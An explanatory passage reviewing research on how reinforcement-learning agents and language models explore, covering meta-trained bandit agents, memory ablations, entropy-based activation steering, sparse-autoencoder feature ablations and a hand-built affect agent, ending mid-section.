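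Coverage also has a weakness, because an agent can see more without learning more. In the alarm example, the agent that plays with the display sees a greater variety of observations, but the agent that inspects the machine learns more about it. Researchers can instead test how useful an agent's experience is. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic objectives in agents that learn a predictive model of their world, and measured how well the agents then handled new tasks. Agents did best when their reward combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over their lifetime.

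## Exploration that emerges from memory and reward alone

An agent can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. If it trains on many related tasks and can remember what has happened in the current one, gathering information early brings more reward later, so ordinary training can reinforce exploration. The internal state to test is the agent's memory. Researchers have tested it by shortening it and by overwriting it, and these experiments support different conclusions.

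### Training across many tasks

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a long series of tasks that differ in detail but share a structure. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. In the first experiment, the network played 20,000 two-armed bandits, with 100 choices in each. At every step it received its last action and the reward that followed. The hidden state reset for each new bandit, while a training algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights to increase total reward.

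Once its weights were fixed, the network could adapt to a new bandit only through its hidden state. It still learned which arm was better, and did so more efficiently than Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound rule. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance.

Good performance doesn't show that an agent seeks information, because in many bandits it can do well by always choosing the arm it currently believes is best. Wang and colleagues therefore built a task in which the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. One of ten arms gives 5 points and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good arm changes from task to task. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1 point, and the amount identifies the good arm. For example, a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 gives 5 points. The agent gets five pulls per task.

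On the first choice, the informative arm yields 0.55 points on average and each of the others yields 1.4. The trained agent chose the informative arm first and then the good arm four times, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. An agent that tried the ordinary arms one by one until it found the good one would average only 11. The first choice is clear evidence of directed exploration, because the agent gives up 0.85 points on average and gains only information in return.

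Besides reward, the training objective included a term that encouraged varied choices at first and shrank to zero by the end of training. The finished agent had no such incentive, but the term may have helped it discover the informative arm.

### Memory as an estimate of the task

A memory that supports this behaviour could work as a belief state, a running estimate of which task the agent is in. Suppose one arm gives a reward on 75% of pulls and the other on 25%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the left arm gives a reward on the first pull, the probability that it is the better arm rises from 50% to 75%. If it gives another on the next pull, the probability rises to 90%. The agent needs to remember only this probability, not the whole history of pulls and rewards.

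Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the idea by comparing two agents. One kept its hidden state throughout a task. The other lost its hidden state after every episode (one attempt at the task), but from the second episode on it received the task's identity as an input. In a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 points out of 10. They also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end, searching for it in the first episode and going straight to it in the second.

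Alver and Precup conclude that the first agent's memory holds a belief about the task. The experiment shows that such a belief would be enough to produce the behaviour, but the agent could behave the same way for a different reason. The tasks also never required the agent to give up reward for information, because either arm was an equally good first guess and the corridor agent had to search to get its first reward.

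Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined what trained agents hold in memory. In a simple bandit, an ideal player needs to remember only how often each arm has given a reward and how often it has not. They trained a separate network to translate between these counts and a trained agent's hidden states, and the translation was fairly accurate. But in the bandit tasks it was often at least as accurate for untrained agents. They suspect that even a random recurrent network retains some information about what it has seen. Finding the counts in a hidden state therefore doesn't establish that the agent uses them.

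### Removing three conditions in turn

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes that exploration emerges from reward-seeking under three conditions. The same task must recur, so that information stays useful. The agent must remember earlier episodes. Training must give the agent credit for rewards that its actions make possible in later episodes.

Their agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicted the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. Its memory was the length of this record in tokens, the small units that make up the record. The agent played three-armed bandits and a gridworld called Frozen Lake, where it had to reach a goal without falling into holes and earned more for arriving sooner. Each task lasted a block of episodes, with a fixed chance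 after each episode that a new task would begin.

Rentschler and Roberts then weakened each condition in turn. They scored performance on a scale where 0 matches a player who acts at random and 1 matches a player who already knows the best actions.

| Condition weakened | Setting | Bandit score | Gridworld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 episodes per task on average, 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
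| Recurring task | 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Recurring task | 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Recurring task | 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory | 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory | 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory | 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory | 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not reported |
| Credit across episodes | None | Little change | 0.408 |

The gridworld agent needed a longer memory because its episodes took more steps. In the bandit, shortening the memory to 256 tokens raised the score, which fell to chance only at 32 tokens. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs both a recurring task and a memory to emerge, but does not always need the agent to assign credit across episodes.

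The agent did not have to explore to learn, because its training data came from players that acted at random. An agent trained on its own actions may not learn to explore, even if it has memory and reward and the task recurs. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which an agent can't learn to use information until it gathers some, and has no reason to gather information until it can use it. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that when exploring reduces reward at first, agents trained on total reward can learn to avoid exploring, and longer training doesn't help. It instead trains one policy to explore and another to exploit.

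### Why credit across episodes mattered little in the bandit

Without credit across episodes, the network learns to predict only the reward from the current episode, so an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward has no reason to value information. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it explores anyway through "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A transformer's predictions may vary with irrelevant details of its record, and this variation could act like the random draws in Thompson sampling.

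For example, suppose the agent's predictions average 0.6 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B, and irrelevant details shift each prediction independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent picks B about 36% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05 as evidence accumulates, it picks B about 8% of the time. The agent would explore early and explore less later, even though it received no reward for exploring.

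To support this account, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent many times on the same bandit, each time first filling its memory with different episodes of random play. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform later. Pseudo-Thompson sampling would produce this pattern, but the agent also received different rewards in each run, which could also explain it. Two runs of a completely predictable agent would diverge as soon as an arm gave a reward in one run and not in the other, then converge as both gathered enough evidence to find the best arm.

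The high bandit score also has a simpler explanation. If each arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's estimate for an untried arm is 0.5. If the first arm it tries gives no reward, its estimate for that arm falls to one third, so it switches to an untried arm. It switches because the untried arm has a higher expected reward, not because trying it would provide information. The agent can sample several arms this way without any randomness in its predictions.

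A better test would hold constant the number of rewards and failures from each arm in the current task, and vary only the irrelevant earlier episodes. Under pseudo-Thompson sampling, the agent should choose each arm with about the probability that it is the best one. If the agent instead picks the arm with the highest estimated reward, it should make the same choice every time, except when two arms are nearly tied.

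In the gridworld, removing credit across episodes lowered the score by 0.262, well outside the margin of error. Rentschler and Roberts think the substitute for Thompson sampling breaks down when the network has to predict rewards many steps ahead. That may be right, but we can't tell from the size of the drop how much of it came from worse exploration.

### Why the score cannot isolate exploration

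Rentschler and Roberts argue that total reward is the best measure of exploration, because agents that explore find better strategies. But total reward, like the game scores of curiosity-driven agents, depends on both exploration and exploitation, and cutting the memory interferes with both.

Suppose three arms give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points on average. One agent tries them in rotation and forgets every result. Another picks an arm at random and stays with it forever. Over many runs, both average 0.5 points per pull, which is a normalised score of 0, even though the second agent barely explores. A score of −0.052 with a 32-token memory could therefore come from either kind of behaviour.

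Shortening the task causes a similar problem. When each task lasts for one episode, nothing the agent learns can help it later, so every agent should score about 0 however much it explores. In the same experiment, the score for Thompson sampling, which explores by design, fell from 0.614 to −0.066. An agent trained on such short tasks may well have stopped exploring, but its score would have fallen even if it hadn't.

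The gridworld study also includes maps of where the agent went during ten runs in one grid, which measure exploration more directly. The maps don't clearly show the shift that Rentschler and Roberts describe, from visiting a broad range of squares early to concentrating on efficient paths later. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its time on the starting square and the one below it, compared with 73% from the eighth episode onwards. It probably spent some of that time walking into walls, which the paper describes as a common failure. The agent did learn to avoid holes and reach the goal.

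### Separating gathering from use

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, offer a measure that could tell the two losses apart. They give the agent's complete record to an ideal player, which makes the best possible use of it, and calculate two gaps:

- exploration gap = best possible return − ideal player's return
- exploitation gap = ideal player's return − agent's own return

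The sum of the gaps is the total reward the agent failed to earn. In the invented bandit, the ideal player chooses the arm with the highest average reward in a long record.

| Agent | Agent's return per pull | Ideal player's return | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every arm in rotation, remembers nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Picks one arm at random and stays | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

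Grams and colleagues used the measure on language models that searched a grid of rooms for balls worth different numbers of points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, collected 11.38 points on average, while a player that moved at random collected 3.13. The ideal player could earn 14.22 points using GPT-4o's record and 14.18 using the random player's, so the two had discovered almost equally valuable information, which comparing their own scores would not have shown.

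To apply the measure to the memory experiment, a researcher would save the full record outside the agent, so that shortening the agent's memory doesn't shorten the record. If the exploration gap stayed small at 32 tokens while the exploitation gap grew, the agent would still be gathering information and would have lost only the ability to use it. If both gaps grew, the agent would also have become worse at gathering information.

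As the random player's result shows, an agent can gather a lot of information by accident, so a small exploration gap does not prove that it was looking for any. Measures of coverage have the same weakness. *METTA* (2026), for example, scores agents by how much of a maze they visit and how little successive episodes overlap. These scores distinguish exploration from reward, but not from aimless wandering.

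Wang and colleagues' informative arm would fill this gap. The agent makes its first choice before it has anything to remember about the current task, so that choice shows whether it seeks information, even if it can't use the answer. A run-time test would cut the memory of a trained agent, which might keep choosing the informative arm because it learned to do so in training. A training-time test would train a new agent with a memory too short to hold the answer, and that agent should learn to choose an arm with a higher immediate reward instead. The task would also test the pseudo-Thompson account, because an agent trained without credit across episodes should never accept 0.55 points when it expects 1.4 from another arm.

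### Overwriting the memory

Researchers can also replace a memory's contents instead of shortening it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that navigates small mazes. Each maze is a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles on about 30% of its squares, and the agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around itself. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. Training favoured agents whose last trip through each maze was short, so an agent could search on earlier trips without penalty.

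In a new maze, the agent wanders at first and then settles on a good route. After that, its hidden state repeats the same loop on every trip. Li and colleagues found that the shape of this loop reflects the route. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the hidden state that correlate with features of the path, such as its length and angle. The ten strongest directions all had correlations above 0.7.

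The team then tested whether the agent used these directions to navigate:

1. They let the agent settle on a route and saved its hidden state.
2. They re-expressed that state in terms of the directions from the correlation analysis.
3. They replaced some of the values with random numbers and left the others intact.
4. They converted the result back into a hidden state and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode.
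5. They counted the steps until the agent settled on the best route.

| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Blank | About 250 steps |
| Complete saved state | About 50 steps |
| Saved state with only the most correlated directions kept and all others randomised | About 50 steps |
| Saved state with only the most correlated directions randomised | About 250 steps |

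The third row is the important control. Disturbing most of the hidden state left the advantage intact, so adding noise to the memory is not enough to make the agent search again. The fourth row is also evidence against general damage, because an agent that could no longer navigate should have taken longer than one starting with a blank memory, and this one took about as long. In this agent, the most correlated directions were both necessary and sufficient for skipping the search.

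Li and colleagues report the peaks of histograms rather than averages with margins of error, and they ran the intervention on only one kind of agent. Another useful control would be to use a settled state from a different maze. If the agent followed the wrong route, the state must contain knowledge of a particular maze. If it still settled quickly, the state might instead contain something more general, such as a tendency to commit to a route.

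*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports the same four conditions as the 2026 study, with the same peaks of 250, 50, 50 and 250 steps. The two papers share a first author and use the same type of maze, field of view and network. The 2025 paper is almost certainly an earlier report of the same experiments, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

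The earlier paper reports that the agent reached the goal 96% of the time across 10,000 unfamiliar mazes. Injecting random signals, or signals from weakly correlated directions, barely improved navigation. The paper also reports that disturbing the most correlated directions doubled path lengths and halved the success rate. If this happened while agents were still searching, those directions would matter for navigation in general, not only for remembering a finished route.

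### Ending a search and starting one

The injection experiment shows that stored knowledge can end a search or make it unnecessary. This is a causal effect of an internal state on exploration, but it differs from the one in most theories of exploration, where uncertainty makes an agent start searching. Telling a diner where to find an excellent restaurant will shorten the diner's search, but it won't reveal whether uncertainty, boredom or habit prompted the search.

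Randomising the most correlated directions doesn't show whether uncertainty causes exploration either. The agent searched again, but it had lost its knowledge of the route and had little choice but to search. Testing the effect of uncertainty would require changing how sure the agent is without changing its best guess.

In a bandit task, two histories can give the same estimated reward rate from different amounts of evidence. Suppose an arm gave a reward on 1 of 2 pulls in one history and on 8 of 16 in another. If all reward rates were equally likely beforehand, the estimate is 0.5 in both cases, but its standard deviation is 0.22 after the shorter history and 0.11 after the longer one. The researcher would keep the other arm's record the same, save the agent's hidden state after each history, and copy each state into new runs. If uncertainty drives directed exploration, the agent should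 choose the first arm more often when given the state from the shorter history.

The copied states could also differ in the agent's estimate of how much time has passed, and an agent should explore less as the end approaches. Rentschler and Roberts's task design avoids this problem because a task is equally likely to end after any episode, so the time already spent doesn't help predict the time left.

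The test must also specify the source of the uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that two common sources should have opposite effects on exploration. The agent should explore more when an arm's average payoff drifts quickly, because old information goes out of date, and less when individual payoffs are noisy, because each pull reveals less. Both make the agent less sure of its estimates, so a researcher who found one direction for "uncertainty" in a hidden state and pushed along it could raise both kinds at once, see no change in exploration, and wrongly conclude that uncertainty has no effect.

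## Uncertainty signals in language model agents

In 2024, researchers found a direction in a language model's activations that was linked to uncertainty about what to do. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model's choices in a bandit task much more varied. It is less clear whether the varied choices served to gather information, or whether the model uses this direction when its activations are not altered.

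### How a language model plays a bandit

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. A researcher can make it play a bandit by writing a prompt that describes the options and asks for a choice. A program reads the choice from the model's reply, draws a payoff, and adds both to the prompt. The model then chooses again. Its weights stay fixed, so it can learn which option is better only from the record in its prompt.

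*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way and found that these early models often settled on one option before they had enough evidence. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) found the same problem in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The model chose between two buttons whose payoffs varied around fixed averages with a standard deviation of 10 points, and wrote a short "thought" before each choice. The averages were 95 and 105 in one version, 99 and 101 in another, and 100 for both in a third. In all three, the model usually committed to one button after a few presses.

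In one run with equal buttons, the model pressed each button twice, and Button 1 averaged 97.7 points to Button 2's 92.7. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 10 points by chance alone, so the five-point lead was very weak evidence that Button 1 was better. The model still pressed Button 1 for the rest of the run, even though it wrote that it would check Button 2 from time to time.

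The version with averages of 99 and 101 is a better test, because an agent loses nothing by settling on one of two equal buttons. After two presses of each button, the worse one has the higher observed average about 42% of the time. After 25 presses of each, this still happens about 24% of the time. An agent that stops comparing after four presses therefore gives up useful information, and the model often committed to the wrong button.

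Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, barely changed the early commitment, even when Rahn and colleagues raised it until the model could no longer produce valid choices. To see why, they stopped the model after each token of a thought and generated 20 continuations from that point. Early in the run, the probability of choosing each button shifted over the course of the thought. By step 17, the thought no longer affected the choice, so making its wording more random could not change the choice.

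### Building a steering vector from entropy

Rahn and colleagues then changed the activations directly, using a six-step method they call entropic activation steering. Entropy here measures how varied the model's choices are when it answers the same prompt many times.

1. The model plays 65 runs of up to 50 presses with two equal buttons, and the researchers save the prompt before every press.
2. For each prompt, they generate 25 replies and calculate the entropy of the choices, h = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of valid replies that choose a given button. With two buttons, h is 0 if every reply agrees and 0.69 if the replies split evenly.
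3. They record the model's activations z at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt.
4. They subtract the average activations z̄ of that run, which leaves what was distinctive about this moment in it.
5. They average these differences over all the prompts, giving more weight to prompts with higher entropy.
6. When the model plays new games, they add the result to layer 16 as it writes each token.

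The steering vector u and the steered activations are

u = Σ h(z − z̄) / Σ h

steered z = z + βu

where β sets the strength of the push and was usually 2. Here is the calculation for one invented run of three presses, with two activations instead of thousands. The run's average activations are (3, 3).

| Press | Choices in 25 replies | Entropy h | Activations z | z − z̄ | h(z − z̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
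| 1 | 13 and 12 | 0.69 | (4, 1) | (1, −2) | (0.69, −1.38) |
| 2 | 20 and 5 | 0.50 | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.50) |
| 3 | 25 and 0 | 0 | (2, 6) | (−1, 3) | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (0.69, −1.88). Dividing by the total entropy of 1.19 gives a steering vector of about (0.58, −1.58). With β = 2, steering adds 1.16 to the first activation and subtracts 3.16 from the second, which moves the model away from its state at press 3, when its choice was settled.

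The researchers tested the real vector on 100 prompts from games with unequal buttons. Steering raised entropy substantially over a wide range of strengths before the replies became invalid, whereas changing the temperature had a negligible effect. During full games, the steered model was much less likely to commit early. Words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" became relatively more common in its thoughts, while "superior" and "reinforces" were more typical without steering.

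Rahn and colleagues ran a sham control by shuffling the numbers in the vector, which kept its size but changed its direction. The shuffled vector had no effect on entropy. The original vector still worked when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons, and a vector built from slot-machine games worked on buttons. The method gave similar results on a second model, DBRX.

### Does the vector represent uncertainty?

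Rahn and colleagues conclude that language models "explicitly encode uncertainty over their actions". Their experiment shows that something in this direction can make choices more varied, but there are several reasons to doubt their conclusion.

The vector may contain more than uncertainty. Within each run, the differences from the average add up to zero, so the weighted sum captures whatever rises or falls with entropy. Entropy fell quickly as the games went on, so the vector also points from late in a game towards its beginning. Adding it might make the model act as if it had seen only a few results, or as if the prompt were shorter. Researchers could check this by also subtracting the average activations for each step number. If the vector still raised entropy, the stage of the game would not explain the effect.

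Entropy is also a poor measure of directed exploration. Suppose the model has pressed Button A 20 times and Button B twice, with similar payoffs. A model that seeks information might choose B in 24 of 25 replies, while one that repeats its usual choice might choose A in 24 of 25. Both have an entropy of 0.17, compared with about 0.69 for a model that picks at random. A vector built from entropy is therefore more likely to promote random exploration than directed exploration.

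Some of the steered thoughts sound like directed exploration. In one example, the steered model chose Button 1 again to decide whether to stay with Button 2. But the vector could have made such words more likely without making the choices more informative, and the unsteered model had also written about checks it never made. A text version of the Horizon Task would be a better test. If steering promotes directed exploration, the model should choose the less familiar button more often, especially with six presses left instead of one.

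The experiment also doesn't show whether the model normally uses this direction. To test whether the direction is necessary, researchers could remove the part of the model's activations that lies along it and see whether the model's first few choices become less varied. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this test.

The two controls are useful but fairly easy to pass. Shuffling the numbers in a vector may produce a direction in which the model's activations barely vary, and which might have little effect on its output. A stricter control would shuffle the entropy values among the prompts and build a new vector from the same activations. The transfer between tasks is also not very surprising, because the two prompts were nearly identical except that one replaced "buttons" with "slot machines" and "points" with "dollars". Both also included an instruction to explore sufficiently.

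Rahn and colleagues do not report the steered model's points or its regret, the amount it lost by not always choosing the better button. More varied choices can reduce the points earned. When the buttons average 95 and 105 points, a model that always chooses at random loses an average of five points per press. But points alone wouldn't show whether the model explored well. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training language models on bandits reduced their regret, but often by teaching them exploitative strategies that could fail over longer periods.

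In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) developed a task that measures information gathering separately. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The presses themselves earn nothing. As with Grams and colleagues' exploration gap, the researchers score sampling by comparing how well an ideal reasoner could do with the player's evidence to how well an ideal player could do if it also chose what to sample.

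This task could help distinguish a vector that makes the model better at seeking information from one that only makes its choices more random. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, so the first vector should improve sampling and the second should make it worse.

Even newer models have room for improvement. Guiomar and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced the success lost to poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. Every language model lost more from poor sampling than people did. Similarly, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that reasoning models were the most promising for exploitation.

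### Ablating features in an alchemy game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, ran the removal test that the steering study lacked, though in a different task. They had models play *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, people found an average of 42 elements, while Llama 3.1 70B, the open model they studied most closely, found 25. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 found 177.

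The researchers considered two reasons for choosing an element. The first is uncertainty, which is higher for elements the player has rarely used:

U = √(ln T / (n + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts so far and n is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an element used three times has an uncertainty of 1.07, and one used 24 times has 0.43. The second reason is empowerment, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. A regression showed that most of the language models relied on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment, whereas people used both.

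To look for these quantities inside the model, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a second network that turns a layer's activations x into a list of features f, then uses the features to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = W′f + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and W′ and the constants b and b′. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, as well as strong use of many features at once. Ideally, only a few features are active at any moment and each corresponds to something recognisable. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers can then adjust these features to steer a model.

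Pan and colleagues picked the features that correlated most strongly with uncertainty and with empowerment. The uncertainty feature was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the empowerment feature was in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. They suggest that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before later layers have processed empowerment.

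The researchers then ablated each selected feature by setting it to zero while the model played. Without the empowerment feature, the model relied on empowerment even less, which is evidence that the feature affects this strategy. This result also counts against a strict version of the "too fast" explanation, because if the first layers had already fixed the choice, altering layer 72 could not have changed it. But the model's weight on empowerment was already close to zero before the ablation, and the paper reports no comparison with ablating an unrelated feature. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the corresponding feature had little effect.

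Ablating the uncertainty feature in the 70B model made most of its attempts invalid, leaving too little data for the regression. Partly weakening the feature, or strengthening it, also damaged performance. These results show that the model needed the feature to play, but not that it needed the feature specifically for exploration. The uncertainty formula depends only on the number of attempts and how often the player has used an element, so a feature in layer 2 might just detect words that appear repeatedly in the prompt. Losing that ability could make it hard for the model to read the list of available elements.

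In the 8B model, ablating the uncertainty feature left enough valid attempts to analyse. The model relied much less on uncertainty, but it also discovered far fewer elements. General damage could explain both results. Suppose a model prefers a rarely used element to a common one 80% of the time. If damage makes half of its choices random, this falls to 65%, and the weight in a logistic regression falls by more than half, from 1.39 to 0.62, even though the damage did not target uncertainty. A drop in the weight on empowerment would normally help to reveal such damage, but that weight was already too close to zero to fall much.

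Each feature may also combine several concepts. Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than the layer has activations, so different concepts can have separate features. Pan and colleagues used only as many features as activations, with a very small penalty for using many features at once. A larger autoencoder might have separated uncertainty from whatever the model needs to read the game's history.

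Pan and colleagues published a later version at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It puts more emphasis on reasoning and reports that GPT-4o reasoned briefly, while a DeepSeek reasoning model repeatedly analysed past attempts. It still concludes that uncertainty appears in earlier layers than empowerment.

### Steering newer models

More recent experiments have both strengthened and weakened signals. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five open models to list as many different animals as they could. Like people, the models named several related animals, such as sea creatures, before switching to another group. The researchers treated switching groups as exploration and staying in one as exploitation.

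Researchers found a direction in the activations that predicted a switch just before it happened, and steered the models along it. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of animals that began a new group rose from 29% to 70% when they steered one way and fell to 7% when they steered the other way. They compared these effects with those of random vectors of the same size at right angles to the original. Steering worked in all five models, although its effects varied between layers, and steering to reduce switching had a weaker effect in one Llama model.

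This is better evidence than raising entropy alone, because the downward push also reduced a behaviour that the model normally shows. But the downward push may have harmed the model's ability to do the task. One list produced under it had 21 names but only 10 different animals, with "cow" and "goat" appearing four times each. A model that keeps repeating farm animals will rarely switch groups, even if the push has nothing to do with exploration. Switching also only loosely matches exploration as bandit researchers define it, because the model was retrieving animals it already knew about and received no new information about its surroundings.

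*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a related signal in Gemma 3 27B, which could either answer a question or decline to. Steering from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the model could still answer questions normally. However, the researchers built the steering vector by comparing cases where the model favoured answering with cases where it favoured declining. The vector may therefore have changed the decision directly rather than through a more general sense of confidence.

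Declining to answer is not exploration, but the same method could test exploration in a task where the model can pay for more information before it answers. If low confidence drives information seeking, steering confidence down should make the model pay more often, mainly when the information could change its answer.

A third experiment shows that researchers may be able to read a signal easily but struggle to control behaviour through it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They could predict how decisive the model was from its activations for the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, where lower entropy over its possible moves counted as more decisive. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77.

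They then tried to make the model choose a particular move by adding a direction associated with it. This worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for those 12 tokens with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

This result doesn't contradict Rahn and colleagues, because Okcu and colleagues tried to change which move the model made, not how decisive it was, and tested only a few kinds of edit. The model could also see the whole grid, so it had no need to explore. But the study by Okcu and colleagues does support the concern about the stage of the game, because a prediction based on reasoning length alone reached a correlation of 0.64. Much of the apparent decisiveness signal may have reflected how far the reasoning had progressed.

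Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's preferred move in every case where it gave its eventual move a probability below 70% at that point, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. In a model that reasons at length, the earlier text may preserve a decision even when researchers alter the activations for the last few words, so tests of uncertainty in these models may need to change both the text and the activations.

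### Stated intent and actual exploration

A model's reasoning text can affect what it does, but a written plan to explore may not mean that the model explores. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models proposed experiments in small batches, for example by choosing the ingredients and temperature of a chemical reaction. The researchers looked up the results in seven existing datasets instead of running the experiments.

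The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. Another language model rated how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, on a scale from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues compared these ratings with how rare the proposed choices were, how much they differed from earlier experiments, and how much new ground they covered. They adjusted for exploration being easier and more common early on. Stated intent did not correlate with rarity or difference from earlier experiments, and had only a weak positive correlation with coverage.

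The narrow range of stated intentions might partly explain this. If the models state a similar wish to explore in nearly every trace, even a real relationship between stated intent and behaviour will be hard to detect. But when the models could use a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each possible experiment, stated intent correlated positively with all three measures, so a relationship was detectable from the ratings in at least some conditions.

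Akke and colleagues argue that the models intend to explore but are bad at finding uncertain options, because they stay too close to the experiments listed in their prompts. To test this, they removed the list but kept the tool, which could still learn from past results. The models then chose uncertain options about as often as Thompson sampling does, and their stated intent matched their behaviour more closely. Telling the models to explore had no effect on any measure of exploration.

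Removing the list tests the causal effect of the prompt's contents, and the result suggests that the list reduced exploration. The test doesn't identify an internal state that caused the change. Without the list, the models also had to rely more on the tool, which could recommend uncertain experiments, so some of the extra exploration may have come from the tool. Removing the list did not clearly improve or worsen the models' overall results.

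It is also hard to know whether the models "sincerely" intended to explore, as Akke and colleagues put it. Writing about exploration may be a habit learned from scientific text, with little connection to how the model chooses experiments. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that what the model writes does influence its choices but gives too little guidance. The sentence that Okcu and colleagues inserted named a specific move, whereas a plan to "explore more" leaves the model to work out which of thousands of possible experiments would be informative. Without the tool, these models did that poorly. Their proposals were more similar to earlier experiments than those of every statistical method tested, except one that changes a single component of the best result so far.

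## A small agent with a built-in affect signal

Researchers studying a language model have to find an uncertainty signal before they can change it, and they may pick the wrong one. Sanyal (2026) avoided this problem in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* by writing a small agent by hand. The agent moves around simple grids and corridors, never learns, and has no hidden parts. One version computes an affect signal, a rough analogue of mood made up of valence (good or bad) and arousal (calm or agitated). These variables have exact formulas, unlike the emotion-like patterns that language models learn from text. In free play, the version with affect looks around far more than the others. But Sanyal's lesion tested a different part of the agent, so the cause of the extra looking is still uncertain.

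### Three versions of the agent

All three versions choose actions the same way. For each possible action, the agent predicts what it would sense over the next few steps, scores the prediction, and takes the action with the highest score.

The baseline is a request confirmation network (ReCoN), in which small routines check expectations against sensors. It keeps no trace of a stimulus after the stimulus ends. The second version adds a recurrent loop that prolongs sensation. The idea comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who calls a self-sustaining sensory loop an "ipsundrum". The third version keeps the loop and adds affect.

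The sensory input I runs from −1 for pleasant scenery to 1 for something harmful. In simplified form, the loop makes three calculations at each step:

N = I + pE + b

new X = dX + (1 − d)N

new E = kX

N is the strength of the sensation, X is a running average of it, and E is the feedback that enters the next step. N and E are limited to values from 0 to 1. The constant b is 0.5, d sets how slowly the average changes, and p and k set the strength of the feedback. If we ignore b, each step after the stimulus ends keeps a fraction d + (1 − d)kp of the previous average. With invented values of d = 0.8 and kp = 0.5, this fraction is 0.9, so about 35% of the average remains after ten steps.

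The affect version also keeps a "body budget", which harmful input depletes and pleasant input replenishes. Valence is high when the budget is near its target. Arousal rises with the demands on the budget and with errors in predicting it. Both enter the action score:

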